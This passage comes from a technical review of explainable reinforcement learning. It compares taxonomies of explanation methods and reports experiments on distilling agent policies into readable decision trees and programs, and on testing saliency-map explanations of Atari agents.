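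They also assign each method to a category by its main aim, hoping to avoid ambiguity, but linear model U-trees, which are trees with a small formula at each leaf, appear under both the agent model and the state. Puiutta and Veith had listed the same method as both global and local, so it is no easier to place in the new scheme. The reward category is also very broad, and includes methods for dividing a shared reward among a team of agents during training, which help the agents learn as much as they help people understand the agents.

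### Sorting by the causes people cite

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) adapts a psychological model by Böhm and Pfister of the causes people mention when they explain behaviour. Someone with a scratched hand might say that they are clumsy, that they tripped, and that they feared an injury and put out a hand to break the fall. Often they just say "I tripped" and leave the listener to infer the rest.

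The version for agents has seven elements: perception, expectation, disposition, goal, action, event and outcome. An expectation is a social or cultural norm that the agent should respect, and a disposition is a temporary internal condition, such as having crossed a safety threshold. An event is something outside the agent's control, such as a slipping wheel.

This scheme is useful for identifying what researchers haven't attempted. Dazeley and colleagues find that most existing work fits a simplified version with only perception, action and outcome. They see an opportunity to explain goals in agents that balance several. Such an agent could report that it chose an action because it was safer than the fastest one.

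The simplified version also separates the explanation methods the field borrowed from those specific to reinforcement learning. In their review of perception, Dazeley and colleagues found very little that was specific to reinforcement learning, since a network processes its input at a single moment in much the same way whether it classifies images or plays a game. Only explanations of why an action was a good choice involve time. This agrees with the argument that a single decision is no harder to trace back to its inputs than a classifier's output.

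The scheme is less helpful for classifying methods, though. Most current methods fall under two of its seven elements, and the perception element includes both heat maps and policies written as programs. None of the elements covers the agent's training history. Dazeley and colleagues also argue that an agent with one preset goal doesn't need to explain it, because users often know the goal or can work it out by watching the agent. But Ng and Russell showed that many different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, so users may not be able to work out the goal by watching.

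### Adding axes, or separating the target from the method

Krajna and colleagues kept scope and timing and added four more axes. The most important is the time horizon. Suppose a passenger asks why a self-driving car stopped. A reactive explanation is that a pedestrian appeared in front of it, while a proactive one is that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian and might have killed them. The other three axes are whether the environment is deterministic or random, whether the policy is deterministic or random, and whether there is one agent or several.

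Anyone who knows the old labels can use this scheme, and its time horizon axis captures long-term consequences that the old labels miss. But six two-way axes give 64 combinations, and the survey's table has only 28 papers. Three of the new axes describe the agent and its environment, so they help more with choosing a method than with understanding what it explains.

Some of the entries are debatable too. Krajna and colleagues call reward decomposition reactive, even though it compares forecasts of future reward. They list a well-known heat-map method for Atari games as global, yet say in the text that such methods explain only the current decision.

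Saulières classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it. A method can explain a policy, a sequence or an action, which provides a category for EDGE and other explanations of an episode that the older distinctions lacked. The explanation might be a heat map, a readable surrogate or a forecast of rewards. The scheme still includes the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations, as part of how a method explains.

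The policy category is large and mixed. Of its 176 works, 49 make some part of the environment readable without changing the policy. One of them writes the reward function as a tree of yes-or-no tests. Milani and colleagues, by contrast, left out papers that explain only the environment. Saulières has no separate target for the effects of training. His scheme also doesn't quite settle where reward decomposition belongs. One paper on it appears under both policies, because it makes the reward function readable, and actions, because it compares choices.

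Here is how all six surveys classify reward decomposition:

| Survey | Category |
|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | Global, post-hoc |
| Krajna and colleagues | Local, post-hoc, reactive; random environment, deterministic policy, single agent |
| Milani and colleagues | Learning process and MDP |
| Qing and colleagues | Reward |
| Dazeley and colleagues | Action, as a contrast with an alternative |
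| Saulières | Action, through expected reward |

Most of these answers are compatible. The method uses information from the reward to explain an action, and the explanation takes the form of a comparison. The conflicts are over the two old distinctions. Puiutta and Veith disagree with Krajna and colleagues about scope, and both groups disagree with Milani and colleagues about whether the method is post-hoc.

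### Counting papers by what they explain

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) combines the surveys by Milani and colleagues and by Saulières with one by Vouros, and sorts the papers they cover by what each one explains.

| Target | Typical question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the agent do this at this step? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which steps decided how this episode ended? | 11 |
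| Policy | How does the agent make decisions in general? | 192 |
| Objective | What is the agent trying to achieve? | 3 |
| Learning | Why did training lead to this policy? | 17 |

Actions and policies, the two targets that the local and global labels were made for, account for 297 of the 328 entries, or about 91 per cent. Saulières, who also found few works on sequences, suggests that this is because nearly all methods for classifiers explain either one decision or the whole model, and researchers in reinforcement learning followed their example. If that is right, the borrowed distinction has influenced which questions researchers ask as well as how they classify the explanations.

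However, the numbers are small partly because of the pooling. All three surveys have categories for actions and policies, but each of the other three targets comes from only one survey. For example, a paper about training could count towards "learning" only if it was in the survey by Milani and colleagues, the only one with that category.

The figure of 17 probably overstates the work on training, too, because it covers the whole "learning process and MDP" category. In the 2022 version of that survey, the category's table lists 13 works: two trace behaviour to particular training data, seven model the environment, and four deal with rewards. The counts also depend on which version of a survey is used. Rachum and colleagues used a 2025 version of Saulières's survey, but the published version has 13 works on sequences, already more than the pooled total of 11. The exact ratios therefore don't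 mean much, although none of these differences comes close to closing the gap with actions and policies.

### A recurring behaviour as a target

Rachum and colleagues argue that all five targets miss habits, which people often want explained. They imagine a music recommender that has access to millions of songs and works well, except that it answers 10 per cent of requests with *The Final Countdown* by Europe. Its operators would urgently want to know why. Explaining one of those choices wouldn't help, because there is nothing wrong with the song or with playing it once. An explanation of the whole policy would also cover everything else the recommender does, most of which is fine.

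Their proposal is to describe the habit with a number and then ask why the number is high. A behaviour measure is any function from policies to real numbers:

m : Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies, and a higher m means that a policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the recommender, m could be the average probability of playing *The Final Countdown* over a fixed collection of requests. Its value would be about 0.1.

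The underlying idea of behaviour comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who analysed habits as tendencies to act in certain ways in certain conditions. Rachum and colleagues take four properties from his account: a behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and concerns only some situations or some kinds of action. For example, they measure a self-driving car's tendency to follow too closely as the probability that it does not slow down, averaged over situations in which another car is close ahead.

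The formal definition is looser than these properties. A function that returns 7 for every policy satisfies it, and so does the expected return, which isn't limited to any particular situation. The definition also covers single actions as a special case, since the probability of going north from square 1 is a function of the policy. Scope then becomes a matter of degree, because an analyst can average over one state, a few hundred similar states or every state the agent visits.

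Two recommenders can also have the same value, 0.1, but behave differently in a way that matters. One might choose the song with a probability of 10 per cent whatever the user asks for. Another might always choose it for one request in ten, say those that contain the word "final", and never for the rest. For the second recommender, an ordinary explanation of a single action could reveal the fault by showing which word triggered the choice. The case for a new target is stronger for the first, where no single choice looks out of place. An analyst could tell the two apart by computing the measure separately for different kinds of request.

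Rachum and colleagues do not implement any explanation method. They work out on paper how three existing ones could be adapted:

1. One method scores each piece of training data by whether it pushed the agent towards a chosen action. With m in place of that action, it would show which data strengthened the habit during a given round of training. It would miss indirect effects, such as an update that led the agent to collect different data later.
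2. Beechey and colleagues' Shapley method divides the agent's return among its input features. With m in place of the return, it would show which inputs the habit depends on.
3. A third method looks for the smallest change to a policy that would reach a chosen return. With m as the target, it would show what has to change to weaken the habit.

They also provide a driving simulator and one worked example of a measure. They pick six situations in which the agent steered or accelerated into a crash two steps later, and average the probabilities of the actions that caused the crashes. They plot this average over a training run in which the agent first learns to avoid collisions by driving slowly in the right-hand lane, then speeds up and crashes more often. In this simple case, they can explain the change without a special method, since the reward for extra speed outweighs the penalty for the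 additional collisions.

Choosing the situations is the hard part. Suppose an analyst measures overtaking by the probability of changing lanes 20 metres behind another car. An agent that overtakes as often as others but waits until the gap is 10 metres would get a misleadingly low score. Overtaking also takes several actions in sequence, which a measure based on one moment can't capture. And some of the chosen situations may never come up for a particular agent, so its responses to them may be arbitrary. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge all three problems and suggest techniques that might solve them. They also say that nobody yet knows whether explanations of behaviours would help people understand agents better.

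### Why the old distinctions survive

The distinctions of scope and timing remain in use because they are easy to learn and the rest of the field shares them. A researcher who brings a method from image classification already knows whether it is local or post-hoc, and readers from other areas understand the label. None of the newer schemes has that advantage, and none has replaced the others.

The newer schemes can also be used alongside the old terms. Krajna and colleagues keep them as their first two axes, and Saulières treats timing as part of how a method explains. Qing and colleagues consider the old classification inappropriate for reinforcement learning, but they still divide explanations into intrinsic and extrinsic when they define the field, and describe extrinsic ones as post-hoc.

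The scope distinction mainly needs more values, such as an episode or a recurring behaviour. The timing distinction merges the question of whether the policy that runs the agent is readable with the question of whether the designer has to prepare for the explanation before training. For classifiers, these two questions usually have the same answer.

| Method | Readable policy runs the agent | Preparation before training |
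|---|---|---|
| Rules learned directly from reward | Yes | Yes |
| Copied tree that replaces the network | Yes | No |
| Copied tree beside a running network | No | No |
| Reward decomposition | No | Yes |

A user who wants to know whether an explanation could misrepresent the agent needs the first answer, while an engineer whose agent is already trained needs the second. The usual definitions of intrinsic and post-hoc fit the rules and the tree beside a running network, but the surveys disagree about the other two.

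## Experiments with policies that people can read

Researchers can obtain a readable policy, such as a small decision tree or a short program, by training it to imitate a trained network or by training it directly on reward. Experiments with both methods measure how large the readable policy has to be and how much reward it gets compared with a network.

### Recent tests of copied policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, copied existing networks into about 40,000 small policies. The tasks were eight simple control problems, four robot simulations and four Atari games in which the policy received the positions of objects instead of pixels. The copies were linear formulas, ordinary and oblique decision trees, and very small neural networks. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, as in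 "x > 1.5", while an oblique tree tests a weighted sum of features, as in "0.6x + 0.5y > 1.5".

The copies almost always matched the original networks on the control problems, but on average they fell short on the robots and Atari games. Small networks tended to do best on the control problems and trees on the Atari games, so no form of policy was best everywhere. None of the copies solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state has 180 numbers. However, the trees had at most 256 leaves, and a larger one might have done better.

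Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed up to 1,024 leaves and copied networks for ten tasks. Six of them show the range of results:

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer (simulated robot) | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander, continuous controls | 262 | 236 |
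| Half-cheetah (running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the other four tasks, the differences were small compared with the variation between episodes. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the tree beat the network at lunar lander because the network had overfitted. But the network was also weak, since it scored below 200, the usual threshold for solving the task.

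They then pruned the trees. Their best method counts how often the agent visits each branch, removes the least-used branches, and runs the smaller tree to check that it still earns enough reward. For the lunar lander with continuous controls, the full tree of 1,024 leaves averaged 237 points, and a pruned tree with only 32 leaves averaged 206. Part of the 32-leaf tree's score is luck, because the trees with 31 and 33 leaves averaged 168 and 194, but most of the full tree's leaves clearly contributed little.

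### Copying a network with VIPER

Much of this work builds on VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted policies that software could check for safety, which is easier with a tree than with a network. VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network takes there, and add it to a pool of examples.
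3. Weight each state by how much a mistake could cost, measured as the gap between the best and worst action values. Draw a training set from the pool in proportion to these weights.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.
5. Let the new tree act for several episodes, record the states it reaches, and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best.

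Without the weights, VIPER is essentially DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed to limit compounding errors. In the four-square world, the weight is 2 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, so VIPER draws top-row states twice as often. In a balancing task, the weight is large when one wrong push would drop the pole.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
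| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, however, the network took pixels as input, while the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which the researchers had extracted from the images. The tree therefore reproduced how the network chose its moves, but not how it processed images.

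VIPER's weights made the trees much smaller. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score at Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. Most of VIPER's nodes were needed only for the last point, because a tree with 127 nodes already scored 20 out of 21. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

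The tree for simplified Pong had a perfect test score, but checking it revealed a fault. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added a single node that chooses a safer action in this situation, then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

Some newer methods leave out step 5. *ReShap*, from November 2026, fits its surrogates only to states that the network visits, so that they stay close to what the agent does. That makes sense when the surrogate only explains the network and the network still chooses the actions. It is riskier when the surrogate replaces the network, since Kohler and colleagues found that, on the control and robot tasks, copies trained this way earned less reward than copies made with DAgger.

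### Matching 99 per cent of actions and earning nothing

A copy can match nearly all of the network's actions and still fail if its one mistake comes at the wrong moment. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a corridor in which the agent starts in the middle. In a version with 100 moves, a door 98 squares to the left leads to a prize of 300, and the right end has a prize of 299.5. The network walks left and goes through the door.

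| Surrogate | Moves that match the network's choice | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 99 of 100 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 1 of 100 | 299.5 |

The surrogate that always goes left makes 98 correct moves, then walks past the door and reaches a dead end, where the only remaining move is to leave with nothing. The surrogate that always goes right loses only half a point, even though it chooses a different move from the network 99 times, because the network would turn back for the larger prize at each of those squares.

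These matches are counted on the squares that each surrogate itself visits, so collecting more states as DAgger does wouldn't reveal the problem. VIPER's weights wouldn't either, because they depend on the worst possible move at each square. At every square up to the door, some move ends the episode with no reward, so all these squares get the same weight. Measuring how much reward each surrogate loses through the moves it actually makes ranks the two correctly, and Bastani and colleagues use this measure in their proof.

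### Trees with formulas in their leaves

In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) found a similar gap between agreement and performance. They copied a network's action values instead of its actions. Each leaf of a linear model U-tree contains a formula that estimates an action value as a weighted sum of the features. They compared this tree with several existing methods, including M5, which also puts formulas in the leaves, and reported the average error in the copied action values.

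| Game | Network's score | U-tree's score | M5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −126 | −155 (0.47) | −179 (0.18) |
| Cart-pole | 176 | 146 (13.8) | 50 (19.1) |
| Flappy Bird | 123 | 98 (0.019) | 78 (0.016) |

In Mountain Car and Flappy Bird, M5 copied the values more accurately than the U-tree but played worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the data, which came from the network's whole training run and so included many situations that only a poor player would reach. M5 fitted all of them equally, while the U-tree fitted the later ones more closely. When they instead collected data from the finished network, the U-tree's scores improved slightly, to −150, 148 and 103.

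Although the trees scored lower, Liu and colleagues could extract rules from them and rank the features. For example, velocity had more than twice as much influence as position in Mountain Car. But the trees trained on the finished network's play averaged between 229 and 453 leaves, each with its own formula. In Flappy Bird, where the features are pixels, a single formula has thousands of weights. Liu and colleagues explained that tree by highlighting its most influential pixels, much as a heat map does for a network.

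### Programs that drive a car

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) copied a neural network's behavior into a short program for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They first wrote a "sketch", a set of rules for the program's form. The sketch allowed if-then branches that each end in a PID controller, a standard formula that corrects an error based on its current size, recent total and rate of change.

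The search starts from a program that behaves much like the network. It tries similar programs and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's in a set of recorded situations. It then runs that program for a lap and adds the situations the program encounters to the set, labelled with the network's actions. The search repeats these steps until the reward no longer improves.

| Measure | Network, easier track | Program, easier track | Network, harder track | Program, harder track |
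|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time (seconds) | 54.3 | 61.6 | 109.7 | 158.9 |
| Variation in steering | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Metres driven before crashing with faulty sensors | 21 | 1,976 | 71 | 1,477 |

The program was 13 per cent slower than the network on the easier track and 45 per cent slower on the harder one, but it steered more smoothly. It also drove much further when two important sensors failed half the time. On four tracks not used in training, the program finished every race, while the network always crashed.

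These advantages may come more from the sketch than from readability. The engineers based the sketch on a type of controller known to work well, and the network had no such help. Without the sketch, a 12-hour search failed to find a program that could complete a lap.

Verma and colleagues also ran the search without the network, using reward alone. This search found a program for the easier track with a lap time of 127 seconds, but none that could finish the harder track. For this search method, copying the network was easier than learning from reward.

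The program for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors. Its target engine speed, on the simulator's scale, is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. That rule is easy to follow, but it takes some knowledge of control engineering to see why the program multiplies the latest change in engine speed by 48.79.

More recent systems have a language model write the program. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a system for multi-player games, the model revises the program until it wins more than 60 per cent of its games, then adds it to a pool of strong opponents. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) combines language models with evolutionary search to produce controllers.

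### Why trees are hard to train on reward

Training improves a network by changing its weights slightly in whichever direction raises the return. This doesn't work for a tree, because the return is flat almost everywhere as a threshold moves and jumps at a few points. For example, in the four-square world with one goal, above square 4, the policy could be "if x < 1.5, go east; otherwise, go north". Moving the threshold from 1.5 to 1.6 changes no action, so the return stays the same and can't be used to decide which way to move the threshold next. Moving it from 1.9 to 2.1 makes the agent go east in the right-hand column too, where it gets stuck.

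Ordinary tree-growing algorithms avoid this problem because they don't use gradients. They try possible splits and keep those that best separate the labelled examples. But an agent that learns from reward has no labels, and its data change as its policy improves. A change near the top of the tree can also redirect many states at once, undoing what the lower branches had learned.

### Soft trees

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, made trees trainable by replacing each yes-or-no test with a degree of "yes":

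μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here β is a list of feature weights, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. If x is 2 and the test is x > 1.5, then μ is 0.62 when α is 1 and 0.99 when α is 10. The tree follows both branches and blends their outputs in the proportions μ and 1 − μ, so a small change in the threshold now causes a small change in behaviour.

A soft tree is hard to read because every test can involve all the features and every leaf contributes to each decision. Silva and colleagues therefore convert it into an ordinary tree after training, keeping only the feature with the largest weight in each test and only the preferred action in each leaf.

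This conversion can badly damage the policy. Suppose a soft tree has learned to test whether 0.6x + 0.5y > 1.5, which is true in every square of the four-square world except square 1. The conversion keeps only x, so the test becomes x > 2.5, which is never true because x is at most 2. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) measured the damage on standard tasks. In cart-pole, the soft tree scored 500, the maximum, and the converted tree scored 128.

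*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) addresses the problem during training, with a penalty that pushes each test in the tree to depend mainly on a few features.

### Making the tree part of the task

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) changed the task instead of the tree. Before each move, the agent has only the range of possible values for each feature. It can test a feature, such as whether x is above 1.5, which incurs a small penalty and narrows that feature's range. It can also make a move, which resets all the ranges to their full width.

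A policy that depends only on these ranges is equivalent to a decision tree in which each test is a branch and each move is a leaf. A neural network can learn when to test and when to move, and the penalty keeps the tree small. The analyst then recovers the exact tree by following both possible results of every test.

Topin and colleagues compared this method with VIPER on a simulated road with three lanes. Driving in the first lane earns 10 per cent less for each unit of distance, and the other two lanes have potholes that each deduct 5 points. A deep tree can weave between the potholes and earn close to the maximum of 50. A shallow tree can't, and does best by staying in the first lane for about 45 points. When tree depth was tightly limited, the new method found this policy, whereas VIPER's tree still imitated the weaving and hit potholes. A good simple policy may therefore differ greatly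 from a simplified version of the network's policy.

On a production-planning task, the method also found trees about four levels deep that performed practically as well as VIPER's trees, which were about six levels deep. But the modified task is harder to learn than the original. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) found that a common family of learning algorithms failed to find the best tree even when the underlying task was simple classification.

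### Training an ordinary tree directly

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, keeps the tree's tests strict throughout training. When the tree chooses an action, each test rounds the value of a smooth curve to yes or no. To update the tree, SYMPOL ignores the rounding and uses the curve's slope. The update is only approximate, but the policy is always an ordinary tree and needs no conversion after training. SYMPOL also bases each update on more experience as training goes on, to keep the tree from changing too abruptly.

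| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Tree copied from network | Converted soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 | −205 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 95 | 94 | 96 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | −1,343 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −150 | −221 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged 51 nodes, while the copied trees in this table averaged 292. SYMPOL matched or nearly matched the network on three tasks but failed at lunar lander. Training the tree directly guarantees that people read the policy that was trained, but that policy can still perform poorly.

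The comparison may also understate how well copying works. Ringer and Tokic's pruned copy, with 32 leaves (63 nodes), scored 206 at lunar lander, although they used the version with continuous controls and a different network. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, also found no clear winner. Their method, DTPO, grows a new tree in each round. Its labels are the previous tree's action probabilities, adjusted towards higher reward. With at most 16 leaves, DTPO beat VIPER at cart-pole by 494 to 367 but lost at pendulum by −628 to −207. VIPER's results depend heavily on the network it copies, which had averaged only 306 at cart-pole.

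Marton and colleagues also show how a readable policy can reveal a flaw in what an agent has learned. They trained an agent to cross a small grid, avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. The agent succeeded every time, but its tree contained no test for the goal. It had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with unreadable policies. After they retrained it with random positions, its new tree included a test for the goal.

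### Does readability cost performance?

Liu and colleagues state as a fact that performance and interpretability trade off against each other. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist known for disputing this idea, challenged it for reinforcement learning in a 2022 paper with Yishay Mansour and Michal Moshkovitz. As Kohler and colleagues report, the paper shows that a small oblique tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. Kohler and colleagues object that nobody has checked whether people can read such a tree. The result also applies only to mazes, and proving that a good tree exists is different from having a practical way to find one.

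The experiments support a limited version of Rudin's objection. Three nodes are enough for a perfect score at cart-pole, so a network's only advantage there is an easier search. Simple policies sometimes do better than networks, as the racing program did on unfamiliar tracks. Kohler and colleagues found that policies had to be simple enough to solve Pong, and they suggest that simplicity can guard against overfitting.

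On harder tasks, trees score lower than the networks they approximate, partly because of their limited size. A tree with enough leaves can approximate a network as closely as desired. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree kept 96 per cent of its network's score with 9,757 nodes, while Ringer and Tokic's, with at most 2,047 nodes, kept only 56 per cent.

Percentages like these can mislead because they depend on the network's own score. A copy of an excellent network can reach only a low percentage of that score and still be the better policy. Ringer and Tokic's smaller tree scored 5,023 and Bastani and colleagues' larger one 4,014, although the two experiments may have used different versions of the task.

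Nearly all these results also depend on someone supplying meaningful features. The trees for Atari games worked from the positions of objects, and the racing program worked from sensor readings. When the input is raw pixels, another system, usually a network that people can't read, has to find the objects first.

### When a readable policy stops being readable

Researchers have not agreed on how large a decision tree can be before people can no longer read it. Vos and Verwer limit their trees to 16 leaves to keep them interpretable. Marton and colleagues describe trees of about 50 nodes as small and interpretable, but they regard VIPER's trees, which can have 1,000 nodes, as suitable only for checking by software, not for reading.

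Counting nodes or leaves is the most common measure of a tree's readability, but it doesn't account for Lipton's point that tracing one decision through a tree can take far less work than reading the whole tree. Ringer and Tokic add that a larger tree may be clearer than a smaller one if its tests use familiar quantities.

Kohler and colleagues therefore use the time a computer needs to choose an action to estimate the effort of tracing one decision, and the size of the program's file to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. They first rewrite every policy as plain Python code, with each calculation on its own line, because with efficient software, large and small policies of the same kind get nearly the same result.

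The two measures can rank policies differently. Trees run faster than small networks, but a small network can take up less space than a tree with a similar number of adjustable values. Both measures are broadly consistent with earlier user studies of classification models, but neither directly tests understanding. For example, a computer multiplies 0.969 by 0.43 almost as quickly as it compares them, but most people find the comparison far easier.

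Policies can also be written as logical rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) record what an agent does and use a program to search for if-then rules that fit. They then measure how well the rules for each action match the agent's behaviour, how much each feature matters, and how far two sets of rules differ in wording and in meaning. For example, "go north if in the right-hand column" and "go north unless in the left-hand column" differ in wording but mean the same in the four-square world.

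Such measures can show that an agent has changed its strategy during training even though its return has stayed the same. They don't show whether a reader would understand the rules, which depends partly on the vocabulary the rules use. In this method, the user supplies that vocabulary in advance, so the rules can include a column only if the user has defined what a column is.

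## Experiments that test explanations of single decisions

Readable policies seldom work from raw pixels, so researchers who study agents that receive only screen images as input often keep the network unchanged and explain one decision at a time. They can map the parts of the screen that influenced the decision, split its expected return by type of reward, or look for a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently.

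### How to make a saliency map

One way to make a saliency map is to calculate gradients. Near the current screen s₀, an action value is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels:

Q(s, a) ≈ w·s + b

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) calculates w as the derivative of the action value Q with respect to the pixels at s₀. The resulting map shows where a tiny change would alter Q most. Such changes tend to produce pictures that no game would show, so the maps can be hard to interpret.

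Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used larger changes that people can picture. They blurred one spot of the screen at a time:

Φ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the screen, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a mask centred on pixel (i, j), close to 1 in the middle and falling towards 0 further out, so Φ is blurred around that pixel and sharp elsewhere. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain, whereas covering it with a grey square would add new edges and a new colour.

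The saliency of the spot is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ)‖²

where π lists the network's raw scores for the actions, before it converts them to probabilities, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences. If a blur changes three scores from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 2), then S is ½(1 + 0 + 4) = 2.5. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 × 80 screen. They made a second map in the same way from the network's forecast of the return.

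Iyer and colleagues also worked with whole objects. Their program finds each object by matching parts of the screen against stored pictures, paints it over in the background colour, and records the change in the action value:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

Suppose going right in Ms Pac-Man has a value of 12. If removing a pellet lowers that value to 9, the pellet scores +3 and counts as a "good" object. If removing a ghost raises it to 17, the ghost scores −5 and counts as "bad".

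Greydanus and colleagues checked their maps in a case where they knew the right answer. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's preferred action, and trained new agents to predict what the expert would do. Control agents got random hints. Both kinds of agent scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The maps differed clearly in all three games, because only the agents with useful hints depended on those pixels. This is good evidence that a blur map can find an important region, but weaker evidence for more elaborate explanations of what an agent is doing with that region.

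### Stories drawn from the maps

Many of these stories concern Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall and score quickly as the ball bounces between the ceiling and the top row. Greydanus and colleagues saw the map of their agent's forecast light up at the far left of the wall and stay lit for 70 frames. They concluded that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode".

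Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test such conclusions. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and collected 46 claims from them. All 46 involved interpreting the bright areas as the agent's focus. Forty (87 per cent) also included a proposed explanation of the behaviour, and only three had more direct experimental support.

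Three claims based on maps held up when tested, so such explanations can be right. One team suspected that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent ignored it. The same team turned a formation of enemies in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left, as it had before, and failed to clear them. Another team suspected that a Seaquest agent didn't understand the need for oxygen, so they ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

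Other claims are hard to test. One paper stated that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would refute that. They recommend that researchers state which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow.

### Why the "aims at tunnels" reading failed

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of this form. They used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can move objects. Moving an object changes the game itself, and ToyBox then draws the matching picture, whereas a blur changes only the picture. The researchers trained their own agents and made gradient, blur and object maps of the same altered scenes.

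The first hypothesis was that a Breakout agent had learned to recognise a partly built tunnel and aim the ball at it. If so, the bright patch on the saliency map should follow the tunnel when the wall slides sideways. Instead, saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have been the reason. But when the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the left, the original pattern did not return.

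They also mirrored the whole scene, which kept the distances between ball, paddle and tunnel the same. The saliency around the tunnel changed here too, so it depended on where on the screen the tunnel was. Watching more ordinary games doesn't separate the effect of the tunnel from the effect of its position, because every tunnel appears in a particular place. An observer who sees the saliency map light up when a tunnel appears naturally connects the two.

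This experiment refutes the idea that the map reveals a general concept of a tunnel. However, Atrey and colleagues compared maps and not the direction of the agent's shots, so the agent might still aim at tunnels, perhaps only at gaps on one side of the screen. Greydanus and colleagues also studied a different agent, which had a memory of earlier frames, so the result provides little evidence about that agent.

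### The score and the enemies in Amidar

The other two hypotheses concerned Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player travels along passages and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
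- changing it to a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

Changing the score reduced the agent's reward in all four versions, typically because the agent died early, so the saliency map correctly marked the score as important. But saliency on the score stayed close to its original pattern whether the reward fell a lot or only a little.

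Atrey and colleagues also measured the correlation between changes in reward and changes in saliency. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps and was slightly negative for blur maps. In the main text, they describe all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, although their appendix lists very small p-values for three of the four. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation.

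The last hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch for nearby danger. In 1,000 frames of recorded play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its object saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or further away, the correlation stayed between −0.06 and 0.04.

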